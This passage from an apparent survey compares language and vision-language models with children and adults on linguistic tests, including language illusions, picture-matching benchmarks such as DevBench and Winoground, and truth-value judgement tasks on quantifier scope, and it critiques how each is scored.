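$$|\Delta_{\text{people}} - \Delta_{\text{model}}| \le \delta$$

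Here δ is the largest mismatch the researcher will tolerate. Suppose people rate "The cats annoy Tim" 1.6 standard deviations above "The cats annoys Tim", and the model's gap is 1.4. For "No boy knew fewer than six guys" and "No boy knew at most six guys", people's gap is only 0.3 but the model's is 1.5. BLiMP's method scores the model as correct on both pairs. With δ at 0.5, the model passes on the first pair, where the mismatch is 0.2, and fails on the second, where it is 1.2.

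The choice of δ is somewhat arbitrary, and the method assumes that a gap in log probability should grow in step with a gap in ratings. Measuring how far two groups of people differ on the same pairs could make δ less arbitrary. The criterion also needs ratings for every pair, which the original BLiMP lacks. The two replication studies by Sprouse and colleagues are a natural source because they collected numerical judgements of hundreds of sentence types.

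Another limitation is that most pairs don't distinguish between good models. If two models both choose "The cats annoy Tim", the pair doesn't show which is more like a person. Tal Golan, Matthew Siegelman, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Christopher Baldassano (2023) therefore looked for controversial pairs, on which two models disagree. They found some in ordinary text and made others with a program that kept replacing words until one model strongly preferred the first sentence and another the second. People then chose between the two sentences, so at least one model had to disagree with them. GPT-2 agreed with people most of the nine models tested, but the constructed pairs exposed clear failures in every model.

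These pairs are an efficient way to compare models, but the scores don't estimate how often a model errs on normal sentences, because the program searches for pairs likely to cause errors. Golan and colleagues also asked people which sentence they were more likely to encounter. This is a judgment of probability, so people might not choose a grammatical sentence if its topic was unlikely.

Language illusions cause a deeper conflict between accuracy and similarity to people. Someone reading "The key to the cabinets are rusty" may not notice that the verb should be "is", because the plural "cabinets" is nearby. A model that always rejects the sentence gets full marks on an ordinary benchmark, but under Dupoux's rule of indistinguishability it ought to lose marks, since people don't always reject it.

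To pass, a model has to make mistakes in the same pattern as people. *Representing number in the real-time processing of agreement*, a study of Arabic readers, explains that this illusion affects ungrammatical sentences but not grammatical ones. For example, readers don't slow down at "has" in "The key to the cabinets has become rusty from years of disuse", even though the plural "cabinets" comes right before it. Matthew Wagers and colleagues suggest that readers search their memory for a matching noun only when the verb doesn't fit the subject, and that they sometimes find the wrong one.

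A test for this pattern needs four sentences, which combine "cabinet" or "cabinets" with "is" or "are". A model resembles people if changing "cabinet" to "cabinets" makes "are" less surprising but doesn't make "is" more surprising. In a model that has failed to track the subject, the change would also make "is" more surprising.

Memory limits produce another illusion. "The patient the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack" is grammatical but very hard to follow. "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John" lacks a verb for the nurse, yet many people accept it. A language model has access to every word of a sentence this short, so if it also accepted the sentence, the cause could not be the same as in people.

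Researchers disagree about whether people who accept an illusion, such as the sentence about Russia, have understood anything. The linguist Tim Hunter argues that they start looking for a meaning, get close enough to feel sure there is one and stop. Leivada and Westergaard reject this account because most of the people who accepted the sentence in their experiments could say what they took it to mean. Some thought it meant that people had been to Russia more times than the speaker had. A language model could match people's acceptance by assigning the sentence a high string probability, but researchers would need to ask it for a paraphrase to find out whether it had arrived at the same wrong meaning.

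Yuhan Zhang, Edward Gibson and Forrest Davis compared language models with people on several language illusions in 2023. One involves sentences like "The books that no student read have ever sold well", in which "no" comes before "ever" but is in the wrong part of the sentence to permit it. Models' probabilities matched people's mistakes more often on this illusion than on the one in "More people have been to Russia than I have", which depends more on meaning. No model matched people on all the illusions.

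## Matching words and sentences to pictures

Infants can't paraphrase a sentence to show what they took it to mean, but they can be tested with pictures. The experimenter says a word or a sentence, shows two or more pictures and records which one the participant takes it to describe.

### From looking to pointing

Roberta Golinkoff, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek, Kathleen Cauley and Laura Gordon developed a version of the matching task for infants in 1987. An infant sees two scenes side by side and hears speech that fits only one of them. Infants who understand the speech tend to look longer at the scene that fits. Dupoux puts this ability at 16 months in a table of tasks.

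Infants also look at whatever is brightest or moves most, so testing one sentence proves little. Suppose they hear "The dog is chasing the cat" and look at the matching scene 60% of the time. They may just like that scene. If they still look at it 60% of the time when they hear "The cat is chasing the dog", changing the sentence made no difference. If the figure falls to 45%, changing the sentence shifted their gaze by 15 percentage points.

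The looking-while-listening task applies the same idea to single words. A child sees two pictures, hears something like "Look at the dog!" and ideally looks longer at the dog. From about age two, children can point instead. The picture vocabulary test of the NIH Baby Toolbox, a set of American tests for children up to 42 months old, has the same format as the swordfish item, with the four pictures shown on a tablet. A child who guesses is right 25% of the time, compared with 50% when there are two pictures.

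The wrong picture a child chooses can show why the child made a mistake. In *BabyVLM-V2*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) classified the wrong pictures in 52 items suitable for young children. Many belonged to the same broad or narrow category as the right answer, and a few had names that sounded similar. If the word were "foot", a child who touched a hand would probably know that the word names a body part, while a child who touched food may have misheard it.

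### One sentence, three wrong pictures

In the Test for Reception of Grammar (TROG), the test-taker picks which of four pictures matches a sentence. For the sentence "The brown horse chases the white dog", one of the wrong pictures shows a brown dog chasing a white horse. Rearranging the same words gives two more wrong pictures that could be used, a white horse chasing a brown dog and a white dog chasing a brown horse.

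| Picture | What a child who picks it may have misunderstood |
|---|---|
| Brown horse chasing white dog | Nothing |
| White dog chasing brown horse | Who does the chasing |
| White horse chasing brown dog | Which color belongs to which animal |
| Brown dog chasing white horse | Which animal is which, though the chaser has the right color |

All four pictures show a horse, a dog, the same two colors and a chase, so a child who knows every word but no grammar can only guess. If one of the pictures showed two cats instead, the child could rule it out by vocabulary alone.

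A single wrong answer may still be a guess, so the diagnosis depends on seeing the same kind of mistake in several items. The child must also be able to make out the drawings. A child who can't tell the drawn horse from the drawn dog may choose the same picture as one who misunderstood the sentence.

### How a model chooses a picture

Some vision-language models measure how well a picture and a text match. CLIP, the best known, turns each picture or text into a list of numbers. It was trained on 400 million captioned pictures to produce similar lists for a picture and its caption. To give it a TROG item, the experimenter computes the similarity between the sentence and each of the four pictures and counts the picture with the highest similarity as the model's choice.

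The model doesn't have to follow instructions or answer in words, but it does have to represent the whole sentence as one list of numbers. If that list mostly reflects which words occurred, "The horse chases the dog" and "The dog chases the horse" will have almost the same list, and the model will do no better than a child who knows the words but not the grammar.

Other models take pictures and text and write a reply. They can answer a multiple-choice question with a letter. Wang and colleagues, for example, used the prompt "Touch the image of 'foot'", followed by four lettered pictures. This requires the model to distinguish several pictures, connect each with its letter and reply in the right format. The experimenter can instead show one picture at a time, ask whether the caption matches it and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

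Tan and colleagues tried the yes-or-no method in *DevBench* with LLaVA 1.6, a model that writes replies. *EgoBabyVLM* later gave very different scores for the same version of the model on the same tests:

| Test | Chance | LLaVA in *DevBench* | LLaVA in *EgoBabyVLM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking while listening | 50% | 57.9% | 100% |
| Picture vocabulary | 25% | 17.6% | 95.8% |
| TROG | 25% | 20.5% | 65.4% |

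The difference presumably comes from how each team obtained and scored the answers. Anyone who saw only the first set of scores would conclude that LLaVA knew hardly any words.

### DevBench

*DevBench*, from 2024, was the first broad set of such tests to include responses from both children and adults. It covers words, grammar and meaning. The table compares the closest of its nine main models to people with an untrained network. For the first five tasks, the figures measure how far a model's responses diverged from people's, so lower is better. For the last two, they are correlations, so higher is better.

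| Task | What people did | People | Closest model | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking while listening | Looked at two pictures | 294 children aged about 1½ to 2½ | 0.008 | 0.087 |
| Picture vocabulary | Picked one of four pictures for a word | 1,780 children and adults | 0.179 | 0.740 |
| TROG | Picked one of four pictures for a sentence | 514 children aged 11 to 12 | 0.576 | 0.908 |
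| Winoground | Judged whether a caption fitted a picture | Adults | 0.250 | 0.258 |
| Word association | Said the first word that came to mind | Over 7,000 children and adults | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| Object categories | Looked at pairs of pictures | 73 infants | 0.138 | 0.246 |
| Object similarity | Picked the odd one out of three pictures | 12,340 adults | 0.397 | 0.054 |

The looking-while-listening task was too easy to separate good models. Eight of the nine models got at least 98.7% of the items right, and the closest model diverged from the children slightly less than two random halves of the children diverged from each other (0.010). The grammar test, TROG, was much harder. The most accurate model, BridgeTower, chose the right picture 62.8% of the time, and every model diverged from the children far more than the children's two halves diverged from each other (0.028).

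Models that scored better also responded more like people. Across eight models, the correlation between accuracy and similarity to people was 0.93 on TROG and between 0.97 and 1.00 on picture vocabulary, depending on the age group. The number of pictures a model had learned from predicted similarity much less well, with a correlation of only 0.14 on TROG.

Some of this agreement is almost automatic. If most people choose the swordfish, a model that strongly favors the swordfish will be close to them however it scores the other three pictures. A better test of similarity would compare the wrong choices separately. Accuracy doesn't guarantee similarity, though. The ninth model, SigLIP, got 92.4% of the vocabulary items right but diverged from people by 0.612, not far from the untrained network's 0.740. Tan and colleagues left it out of the correlations as an outlier.

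Weaker models also resembled younger children, while stronger ones resembled older children and adults. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, went through the same progression during training. Guessing can produce a similar pattern, so this doesn't necessarily show development. CVCL, a small model trained on video from one child's head camera, was much closer to the youngest children (0.468) than to adults (1.170), although its overall score was the same as the untrained network's. Younger children spread their choices more evenly over the four pictures, so a model that knows almost nothing will look more like them than like adults.

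The items on which models and people differed most were often ambiguous. For "lollipop", one of the wrong pictures showed candy, and "horn" and "net" have several meanings. People were better at working out which picture the experimenter probably had in mind, an ability closer to pragmatics than to vocabulary.

The scoring method may explain why every model got the same word-association score. It has an adjustable setting for how strongly a model's similarity scores favor one answer over another, and the researchers chose the value that brought each model closest to people. If a model's similarity scores don't help predict people's answers, the best value is the one that makes every answer equally likely, so all such models get the same result.

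Tan and colleagues noticed that OpenCLIP's score on this task hardly changed during training and took this as a sign that its representations of language hardly changed either. But an untrained network got the same score, so the task probably couldn't have detected a change.

### Natural pictures instead of clip art

*DevBench* used drawings for some tasks, including TROG, whereas models like CLIP learned mostly from photographs, so a low score could mean that a model has trouble with the drawings rather than the sentences. Tan and colleagues therefore treat their results as a lower limit on how closely the models resemble people. But the drawings can't fully explain low scores, since TinyLLaVA, another model that writes replies, scored 78.2% on TROG with the same drawings.

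Wang and colleagues adapted the NIH Baby Toolbox into ten tasks for machines, including looking while listening and picture vocabulary. They replaced the clip art with images cut from video that three infants had recorded with head cameras. GPT-4o labelled the objects and actions, and people then removed unclear pictures. The researchers limited the target words to ones that young children could plausibly know.

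| Participant | Picture vocabulary |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% |
| GPT-4o | 93.7% |
| Adults | 91.8% |
| Model trained on the infants' video | 32.4% |
| Chance | 25.0% |

The adults missed 8% of the items. They know what words like "foot" mean, so they must have erred for some reason other than vocabulary, perhaps because the pictures were blurred or ambiguous. The adaptation removed one visual difficulty but may have introduced another. GPT-5's lead over people means little because only 11 adults took part, each answering ten questions, which gives a margin of error of about five points.

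The new pictures also make the test easier in one respect for the model trained on the infants' video, because they come from the same recordings. When the researchers used pictures from videos that adults had filmed, the model's score fell to 23.4%, which is no better than guessing. By the age of two, children can handle a bigger change, applying what they learn from drawings to real objects. Testing a model only on familiar kinds of pictures does not measure this ability.

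The adaptation replaces eye tracking with multiple choice. Eye tracking measures the proportion of looking time in infants who may not know that they are taking a test, while the machine has to choose A or B. The adapted looking task also reuses the items from the vocabulary task, with two pictures instead of four. This makes the two tests an easier and a harder version of one test, whereas in the original toolbox they cover different ages and require different responses.

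Unlike any child, the model trained on the infants' video also got 22,400 practice questions in the vocabulary format. The comparison with children is still missing. In 2025, Wang and colleagues were preparing an online version for families and expected the study to take a couple of years.

### A test made from the training text

*EgoBabyVLM* points to two other problems with *DevBench*. The looking-while-listening task has only 75 trials covering 28 words, and the vocabulary task includes many words that never occur in the speech some small models learn from. For example, 21% of the vocabulary task's words are missing from BabyView, a collection of 863 hours of video from children's head cameras, so a model trained on it can't know those words, however well it learns.

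The remedy in *EgoBabyVLM* is Machine-DevBench, which a program generates from the words in the training text. The version used in the study has about 3,700 trials, all with two pictures, and covers words that range from very rare to very common. Gemma 4, a language model that also accepts images, writes the captions, and an image generator makes each picture in a realistic and a cartoon style. Of the ten tasks, two test words and eight test grammar. These are some of them:

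| What differs | Example | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | "dog" / "cat" | 1,792 |
| Preposition | "The cup on the table" / "The cup under the table" | 406 |
| Relative clause | "The man feeds the cat that is small" / "The man that is small feeds the cat" | 275 |
| Word order | "The dog is chasing the cat" / "The cat is chasing the dog" | 180 |
| Negation | "The bird is small" / "The bird is not small" | 74 |

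Machine-DevBench includes only words that were in the training text, so it measures how well a model learned from what it was given. In a children's vocabulary test, a child who has never heard "swordfish" gets the item wrong, and rightly so, because the test is meant to measure which words the child knows. Testing only words from the training text is better for comparing methods of learning, but it doesn't show whether a model knows as many words as a three-year-old.

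One result suggests that models can't work out the answers from the pictures alone. A model trained on captioned photographs scored 66.5% overall, but the same kind of model trained on the same photographs and captions, paired at random, scored 48.8%, where chance is 50%. The models trained on BabyView did little better than chance, at 50.5% and 53.6%.

The automatic checks on the pictures are harder to trust. The program kept a word trial only if Perception Encoder, an image-text model, picked the right picture. A model from the same family got 98.7% on the word tasks, the highest score in the study. Gemma 4 checked the grammar trials but scored only 75.5% on them, so screening didn't always give a model family an advantage. Screening does remove trials that are too hard for the screening model, and it may miss mistakes that a person would notice.

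Comparing the word and grammar scores is also risky. LLaVA scored 90.0% on words and 96.8% on grammar, even though understanding the sentences requires knowing the words. The wrong picture for a noun always comes from the same category, such as a spoon for "fork", so the pictures in some word trials may be harder to tell apart.

Sixteen trained models scored similarly on Machine-DevBench and *DevBench*, which is the evidence that the two measure the same thing. But several of the models were near chance on both, which makes a strong correlation easier to get. Giving the Machine-DevBench trials to children would be a more direct check.

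### Two pictures and two captions

Winoground, a 2022 test, guards against guessing by giving every item two pictures and two captions made of the same words, such as "a person sits and a dog stands" and "a person stands and a dog sits". Each caption is right for one picture and wrong for the other, as in the infant test with both sentences. According to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for models that handle images, Winoground's 400 items are meant to be unsolvable from the words or the pictures alone.

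*BEiTScore* (2026) describes the three ways of scoring an item. The text score requires the model to pick the right caption for each picture, and the image score requires the right picture for each caption. The group score requires both. Here are some invented similarity scores:

| | "A person sits and a dog stands" | "A person stands and a dog sits" |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of the person sitting | 0.30 | 0.28 |
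| Picture of the person standing | 0.33 | 0.35 |

The right caption has the higher score in each row, so the model passes on text. But the second picture has the higher score in both columns, so the model picks the wrong picture for the first caption. It therefore fails on images and on the group score. A model can't earn a point here just by preferring one picture, as it could in a test with only one caption.

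*Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) argues that the group score is too strict. It adds up the two correct scores (0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65) and the two incorrect ones (0.28 + 0.33 = 0.61), and counts the item as right if the first total is higher. This method cancels out the model's tendency to score the second picture higher, much as the crossed designs for sentences cancel out a general difficulty with rare words. It also raises the probability of getting an item right by guessing from 16.7% to 50%.

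The table combines their results with those in *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025):

| Model | Text | Image | Group | Matching rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% | 50.0% |
| CLIP | 31.3% | 11.0% | 8.8% | – |
| SigLIP 2 | 37.3% | 13.3% | 10.8% | – |
| SigLIP-B16 | – | – | 10.3% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | – | – | 69.8% | 91.4% |
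| People (estimate from 2022) | – | – | 85.5% | – |

The three similarity models have group scores below chance. SigLIP-B16 scored 67% under the matching rule, which shows that it had learned something about how the words fit together. Its group score hid this because the model tends to score some pictures higher regardless of the caption. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so the best current models would probably score higher.

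Zhu and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's 91.4% as the first result above the human estimate. However, the human figure uses the stricter group score, on which GPT-4.1 got 69.8%. The matching rule also uses the fact that each caption belongs to exactly one of the two pictures. People judged one caption and one picture at a time, so they couldn't use that fact. A fair comparison would apply the matching rule to people's answers too.

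*DevBench* includes Winoground items but uses only one of the two captions in each, so it no longer guards against models that favor one picture whatever the caption. This may be why BridgeTower chose the right picture 73.1% of the time, yet its score for similarity to people (lower is closer) was 0.250, barely better than the untrained network's 0.258. Some of the pictures are also debatable. For example, one is supposed to show a dog standing while a person sits, but the dog is in the middle of a leap.

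## Truth-value judgements: is the sentence true of the story?

The truth-value judgement task uses a story rather than a still picture because a story can also show how things might have turned out. One experimenter acts out a short story with toys while the child watches alongside a puppet worked by a second experimenter. The puppet then says what happened, and the child says whether the puppet is right and why.

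Stephen Crain and Cecile McKee used the task in 1985, and Crain and Rosalind Thornton set out its methods in a 1998 book. In Crain and McKee's version, described in Gordon's *The Truth-Value Judgment Task*, children fed Kermit the Frog a cookie if what he said was true and a rag if it wasn't, which made saying no as much fun as saying yes.

### Meanings that acceptability can't reach

In "He ate the hamburger when the Smurf was inside the fence", "he" can't be the Smurf, but in "When he stole the chickens, the lion was inside the box", "he" can be the lion. Asking people how natural the sentences sound won't reveal this difference, because both sound fine. Sprouse and colleagues left judgements of this kind out of their check on linguists' intuitions.

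Crain and McKee tested the difference by acting out what happened and having Kermit describe it. Children aged two to five gave him the cookie for sentences like the one about the lion and the rag for sentences like the one about the Smurf. They were therefore following a rule about sentence structure, not just refusing to let a pronoun come before the name it stands for.

The task also requires less of a child than an acceptability judgement does. Gordon points out that the child needs only some idea that words may or may not match what happened, and doesn't have to think about the sentence itself. Two-year-olds asked whether commands were "good" or "silly" tended to judge the content rather than the form, and in a truth-value task the experimenter wants them to judge the content.

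The task still doesn't work with everyone. Lidz and Musolino (2002), in *Children's command of quantification*, tested four-year-olds because younger children usually found the task too complex, although Crain and McKee had used it successfully with two-year-olds on other sentences. When Gordon and Filomena Sandalo took a puppet to the Kadiweu of southern Brazil, some of the children, who had never seen one, burst into tears. The researchers couldn't ask yes-or-no questions instead, because Kadiweu has no words for "yes" and "no".

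### Both answers must be possible

Crain and colleagues added a rule for writing the stories, called the condition of plausible dissent. At some point in the story, a different outcome has to seem possible, one that would make the puppet's sentence false if it is actually true, or true if it is actually false.

They proposed the rule to explain a well-known mistake. Children see a picture of three farmers, each feeding a donkey, and a fourth donkey that nobody is feeding. Asked "Is every farmer feeding a donkey?", they often say no and point to the extra donkey. One explanation was that young children misunderstand "every" and expect farmers and donkeys to pair off exactly. Crain and colleagues thought the children were looking for a reason for the extra donkey, and that saying no was the only way to mention it.

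They replaced the picture with a story about a mother and two children who come in from skiing. The children are tempted by bottles of soda, but the mother persuades them to have hot apple cider. Some cups of cider are left over, just as a donkey was left over. Kermit says that every skier drank a cup of hot apple cider, and children who had made the mistake with the donkeys now agreed with him.

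This is good evidence that the children understood "every", but weaker evidence for the rule. Gordon notes that the leftover cups were in the background of the story, while the extra donkey was in plain view. Nobody had tried pointing out the cups to the children. Gordon advises using a story that could turn out either way and keeping distractions out of it.

### Every horse didn't jump over the fence

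The task is most useful for sentences with more than one meaning. "Every horse didn't jump over the fence" can mean that no horse jumped or that not all of them did. Linguists describe this as a difference in scope, which is how much of the sentence a word like "every" or "not" applies to. In logical notation, where ∀ means "for every" and ¬ means "it is not the case that", the two readings are:

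$$\text{none: } \forall x\,[\text{horse}(x) \rightarrow \neg\,\text{jumped}(x)] \qquad \text{not all: } \neg\forall x\,[\text{horse}(x) \rightarrow \text{jumped}(x)]$$

The "none" reading is called surface scope because "every" comes before "not" both in the sentence and in the formula. The "not all" reading is called inverse scope because it reverses them. With three horses, the story can end in ways that make the readings true or false as follows:

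| Horses that jumped | "None" reading | "Not all" reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | True | True |
| Two | False | True |
| All three | False | False |

Only the story in which some but not all of the horses jump distinguishes the two readings. A child who says the puppet is right must have understood the sentence as "not all", while one who says the puppet is wrong has probably understood it as "none". No story can make "none" true and "not all" false, because if no horse jumped, then not all of them did.

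In a 2000 study, Julien Musolino, Crain and Thornton told children the story with two successful horses. Adults said the puppet was right, but children nearly always said it was wrong, because two horses had jumped.

The researchers concluded that the children's grammar didn't yet allow the "not all" reading, and supported this with an argument about learning. They said the Chinese equivalent of the sentence can only mean "none". If Chinese-speaking children started out allowing both readings, nothing they heard would correct them, since every situation that fits "none" also fits "not all". It would be safer for all children to start with "none" alone and for English-speaking children to add the other reading when they heard somebody use it.

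### Donald didn't find two guys

Lidz and Musolino chose the sentence "Donald didn't find two guys" because each of its two readings can be true while the other is false. It can mean that there are two guys Donald didn't find (inverse scope), or that it isn't the case that he found two (surface scope). If Donald is playing hide-and-seek with four friends and finds two, only the inverse reading is true. If he is playing with two friends and finds one, only the surface reading is true.

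They tested 24 four-year-olds and 24 adults in the United States, and the same numbers in Mysore, India, where people speak Kannada. Each person heard four test stories of one kind only, so that noticing one reading wouldn't affect how they took the other. These are the percentages of answers that the puppet was right:

| Group | Only the inverse reading true | Only the surface reading true |
|---|---|---|
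| English-speaking adults | 93% | 97% |
| English-speaking children | 33% | 81% |
| Kannada-speaking adults | 87.5% | 85.4% |
| Kannada-speaking children | 22.9% | 75% |

Adults accepted the sentence whichever reading was true, but children accepted it far more often when the surface reading was true. The children judged unambiguous control sentences correctly at least 94% of the time, so their difficulty wasn't with the words "two" or "not".

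The Kannada results are important because Kannada puts "not" after the object, at the end of the verb, as in "I two book read-not". In English, "not" comes before "two guys", so children might simply interpret the words in the order they hear them. Kannada-speaking children who did this should have preferred the reading "there are two that he didn't", but they preferred the other one, as the English-speaking children did. In both languages the object is inside the phrase that "not" applies to, so the children seem to have been following sentence structure rather than word order.

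Each percentage for children comes from only 12 children and 48 answers, but the children's explanations support the results. When English-speaking children rejected the puppet's statement, 90% of their explanations were that the character had found (or eaten, or ridden) two.

### Changing the context

In *Why children aren’t universally successful with quantification* (2006), Musolino and Lidz then tested the idea that children's grammar lacks the inverse reading. Negative sentences are easier to understand when somebody might have expected the opposite. "Five is not even" is an odd remark on its own but a natural one after "four is even". Five-year-olds heard one of two versions of the story about the horses. In the plain version, two of the three horses jumped over the fence, and the children accepted "Every horse didn't jump over the fence" 15% of the time. In the other, all three horses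 first jumped over a log, and the puppet said, "Every horse jumped over the log but every horse didn't jump over the fence." Children who heard this version accepted the puppet's sentence 60% of the time.

The children who accepted the sentence explained that one horse hadn't made it over the fence, so they had understood "not all". When "and" replaced "but", the acceptance rate was 55%, which rules out that children took the "not" from a negative meaning in "but". A story could not have produced the "not all" reading if the children's grammar lacked it, so Musolino gave up the conclusion of the 2000 study.

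The average was 60% because six of the ten children accepted the sentence in all four stories and the other four never did. The change in context therefore didn't make every child a little more willing to accept it. The experiment also doesn't show whether the four who never accepted the sentence had the reading at all.

Gualmini, Hulsey and colleagues (2008), in *The Question–Answer Requirement for scope assignment*, explain the effect of context by the question a listener thinks the speaker is answering (the question under discussion). On their account, a child first looks for a reading that answers this question. If both readings do, the child charitably picks one that makes the sentence true. If only one does, the child uses that one, even if it makes the sentence false.

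An earlier experiment by Andrea Gualmini shows how this works. A troll has to deliver four pizzas but drives too fast and loses two. The story raises the question "Did the troll deliver all the pizzas?" The puppet then says one of two things, and both are true on the inverse reading and false on the surface reading:

| Puppet's sentence | Inverse reading | Does it answer the question? | Children who accepted |
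|---|---|---|---|
| "The troll didn't deliver some pizzas" | There are some he didn't deliver | Yes: he didn't deliver them all | 90% |
| "The troll didn't lose some pizzas" | There are some he didn't lose | No: he may or may not have lost others | 50% |

The story, the structure and the truth of each reading are the same, so grammar alone can't explain the difference. This is about as close as a story task comes to a minimal pair.

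Gualmini and colleagues extended the result to other sentences. Children accepted "The troll didn't deliver two pizzas" 75% of the time, compared with 33% for the similar sentence about Donald. They accepted "Every letter wasn't delivered" 80% of the time after a story in which a postman lost one letter out of four. That figure isn't cleanly comparable with the 15% for the horses, because the sentence about the letters is passive and the experimenter said it with the stress and rising tone that adults use for "not all".

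Applying the theory also requires knowing which question the child has in mind. If children who hear about the horses are wondering whether all of them jumped, "none" and "not all" both answer it, and they should charitably choose "not all". To explain why they don't, one has to assume that they are wondering about something else, perhaps whether any horse jumped. The experimenter can try to settle which question they have in mind by having somebody ask it aloud.

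### What a wrong answer means

Crain and Thornton wrote that children respond so consistently in a well-designed study that their responses can confidently be attributed to linguistic knowledge. Musolino and Lidz agree when children succeed, but not when they fail. If a child accepts the sentence in a story where the tested reading is true, and gives the right reason, the child has that reading. Rejection is harder to interpret, because the child may lack the reading, have trouble accessing it, or think the question was about something else.

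Other experiments show how easily the answer changes. Scontras and Pearl's *When pragmatics matters more for truth-value judgments* describes a 2010 study by Joshua Viau and colleagues, in which children first judged the unambiguous "Not every horse jumped over the fence" and then accepted "Every horse didn't jump over the fence" 80% of the time. Hearing the first sentence may have made the "not all" structure easier to find again, but it may also have led the children to think the question was whether all the horses had succeeded.

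Scontras and Pearl tried to separate these causes with a mathematical model. It treats the child's answer as a decision about whether the child would use the sentence to describe the scene. The answer depends on how likely the child thinks the horses are to succeed, which question the child has in mind and how easily the inverse reading comes to mind. In the model, the first two factors matter more than the third. The same model can produce adults' or children's answers, depending on the values chosen for these factors. Nobody has measured those values in children directly, so the model shows only that children and adults could be reasoning in the same way.

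Adults are sensitive to context too. *Plausibility guides interpretation* (2026), a manuscript on sentences such as "Every vote doesn't count", combines a corpus study, experiments and a model. It reports that listeners tend to choose whichever reading they think is more likely to be true of the world. A benchmark that treated the adult answer as a fixed standard would therefore also have to fix the story and its background.

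### Stories for language models

Fang, Li and Cong (2025), in *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, gave seven language models a version of the story task. The sentences were in English and Chinese and had two quantifiers, such as "Every child climbed a tree" and "A child climbed every tree". Each sentence had two stories, one for each reading. For "A child climbed every tree", one boy climbs three trees in the story for the surface reading, and three children climb them in the story for the inverse reading.

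The human answers came from an earlier study by Shaohua Fang. Four groups rated how acceptable such sentences were after a story, on a scale from 1 to 7: native English speakers, native Chinese speakers, English speakers learning Chinese, and Chinese speakers learning English. People preferred the surface reading for both kinds of sentence. English speakers accepted the inverse reading more readily than Chinese speakers did.

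The models couldn't provide truth-value judgements, so Fang and colleagues measured the sentence's average surprisal after each story. They took the story that made the sentence less surprising to indicate the model's preferred reading. The table gives results for five of the models, with the surface story first and the inverse story second. Lower figures mean the sentence was less surprising to the model.

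| Model | English "Every … a …" | English "A … every …" | Chinese "Every … a …" | Chinese "A … every …" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 1.4 / 1.7 | 2.5 / 2.6 | 4.0 / 3.4 | 4.9 / 4.0 |
| GPT-2 (English) | 3.4 / 3.8 | 4.6 / 4.3 | 1.9 / 2.1 | 2.2 / 2.0 |
| GPT-2 (Chinese) | 3.9 / 4.0 | 4.2 / 4.2 | 1.9 / 1.8 | 2.5 / 2.4 |
| Llama (English) | 3.1 / 3.4 | 4.4 / 4.0 | 1.4 / 1.6 | 2.0 / 1.8 |
| Llama (Chinese) | 3.2 / 3.6 | 4.3 / 4.0 | 3.2 / 3.4 | 5.1 / 4.9 |

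For "Every child climbed a tree", most models preferred the surface story, as people do. For "A child climbed every tree", the models with a clear preference chose the inverse story, while people prefer the surface story.

The second kind of sentence is the better test, and the models did worst on it. If all the children climbed the same tree, each of them still climbed a tree, so both readings of "Every child climbed a tree" are true in its inverse story. But if three children shared the trees, "A child climbed every tree" is false on the surface reading, so only the inverse reading makes it true.

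But they may have been responding to repeated words rather than scope. In Fang and colleagues' sample item, the surface story for "A child climbed every tree" is about "a boy" and never uses "child", while the inverse story mentions "three children" and "each child". The sentence's surprisal could be lower after the inverse story simply because the word had just appeared. The Chinese sample for "Every child climbed a tree" has a similar flaw, since the surface story contains the whole test sentence and the inverse story doesn't. If the other items are like these, the surprisals partly measure repetition. Measuring an unambiguous sentence such as "One child climbed all the trees" after the same two stories would show how large this effect is.

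Comparing surprisal across languages is even riskier. The English GPT-2 assigned lower surprisal to the Chinese sentences than to the English ones, although it can't have understood them better. This is probably because it breaks Chinese characters into pieces, some of which are easy to predict. Only the two BERT models consistently favored inverse readings more in English than in Chinese, but given this problem, that result is weak evidence that they had learned the difference between the languages.

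Fang and colleagues also calculated how similar the models' responses were to those of each human group. Most scores were above 0.7, where 1 would be a perfect match. For "A child climbed every tree", the models were most similar to native English speakers, even though they tended to prefer the reading that those speakers disfavor. The researchers scored the two readings separately, so a model could apparently score high without preferring the same reading as people.

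In a smaller trial, they asked DeepSeek-R1, a much more capable model from 2025, to state the probability that the sentence would come next. It favored the surface story in 96.7% of the Chinese cases and just over 73% of the English ones, which is closer to the human pattern in both respects. The seven main models date from 2018 to 2023, so their failures are weak evidence of what newer models can do.

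### Questions about pictures and inferences between sentences

Dupoux suggested visual question answering as a machine version of the truth task. A system receives an image and a question about it, which is close to the yes-or-no form of the children's task. Gordon and Jill Chafetz used that form in 1986 to test passives. They showed children a picture of a boy waking up to music and asked "Was the music heard by John?" and "Was John heard by the music?" A picture is enough here because nothing in it is likely to distract the child.

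Testing "every" and "not" with a single picture brings back the problem of the extra donkey, because the picture shows the outcome without the events that made it worth mentioning. If the picture has an extra donkey and a vision-language model answers no to "Is every farmer feeding a donkey?", the model may have misunderstood "every", or it may have learned that people usually ask about whatever stands out in a picture. Several frames or a short video could show the missing events.

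Textual entailment tests replace the scene with a sentence, called the premise. The system labels a second sentence as following from the premise, contradicting it or neither. Given the premise "Two of the three horses jumped over the fence", the sentence "Every horse didn't jump over the fence" follows on the "not all" reading and contradicts the premise on the "none" reading. The format can therefore distinguish the readings as well as a story can. It can also test directly whether a system infers "Not every horse jumped" from "No horse jumped" but not the reverse.

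But a premise leaves out information. "Two horses jumped over the fence" doesn't specify how many horses there were, so a reader can't tell whether all of them jumped, while a child watching the toys can see the third horse. The premise also puts the facts into words in advance, so a system may compare those words with the second sentence without working out what happened.

In the story task, adults accept a sentence if they can find a reading that makes the puppet right. But an entailment item usually has a single correct label, so it penalizes a system that chooses the other legitimate reading. For an ambiguous sentence, it is better to record which reading the system chose and compare it with the readings chosen by people given the same text.

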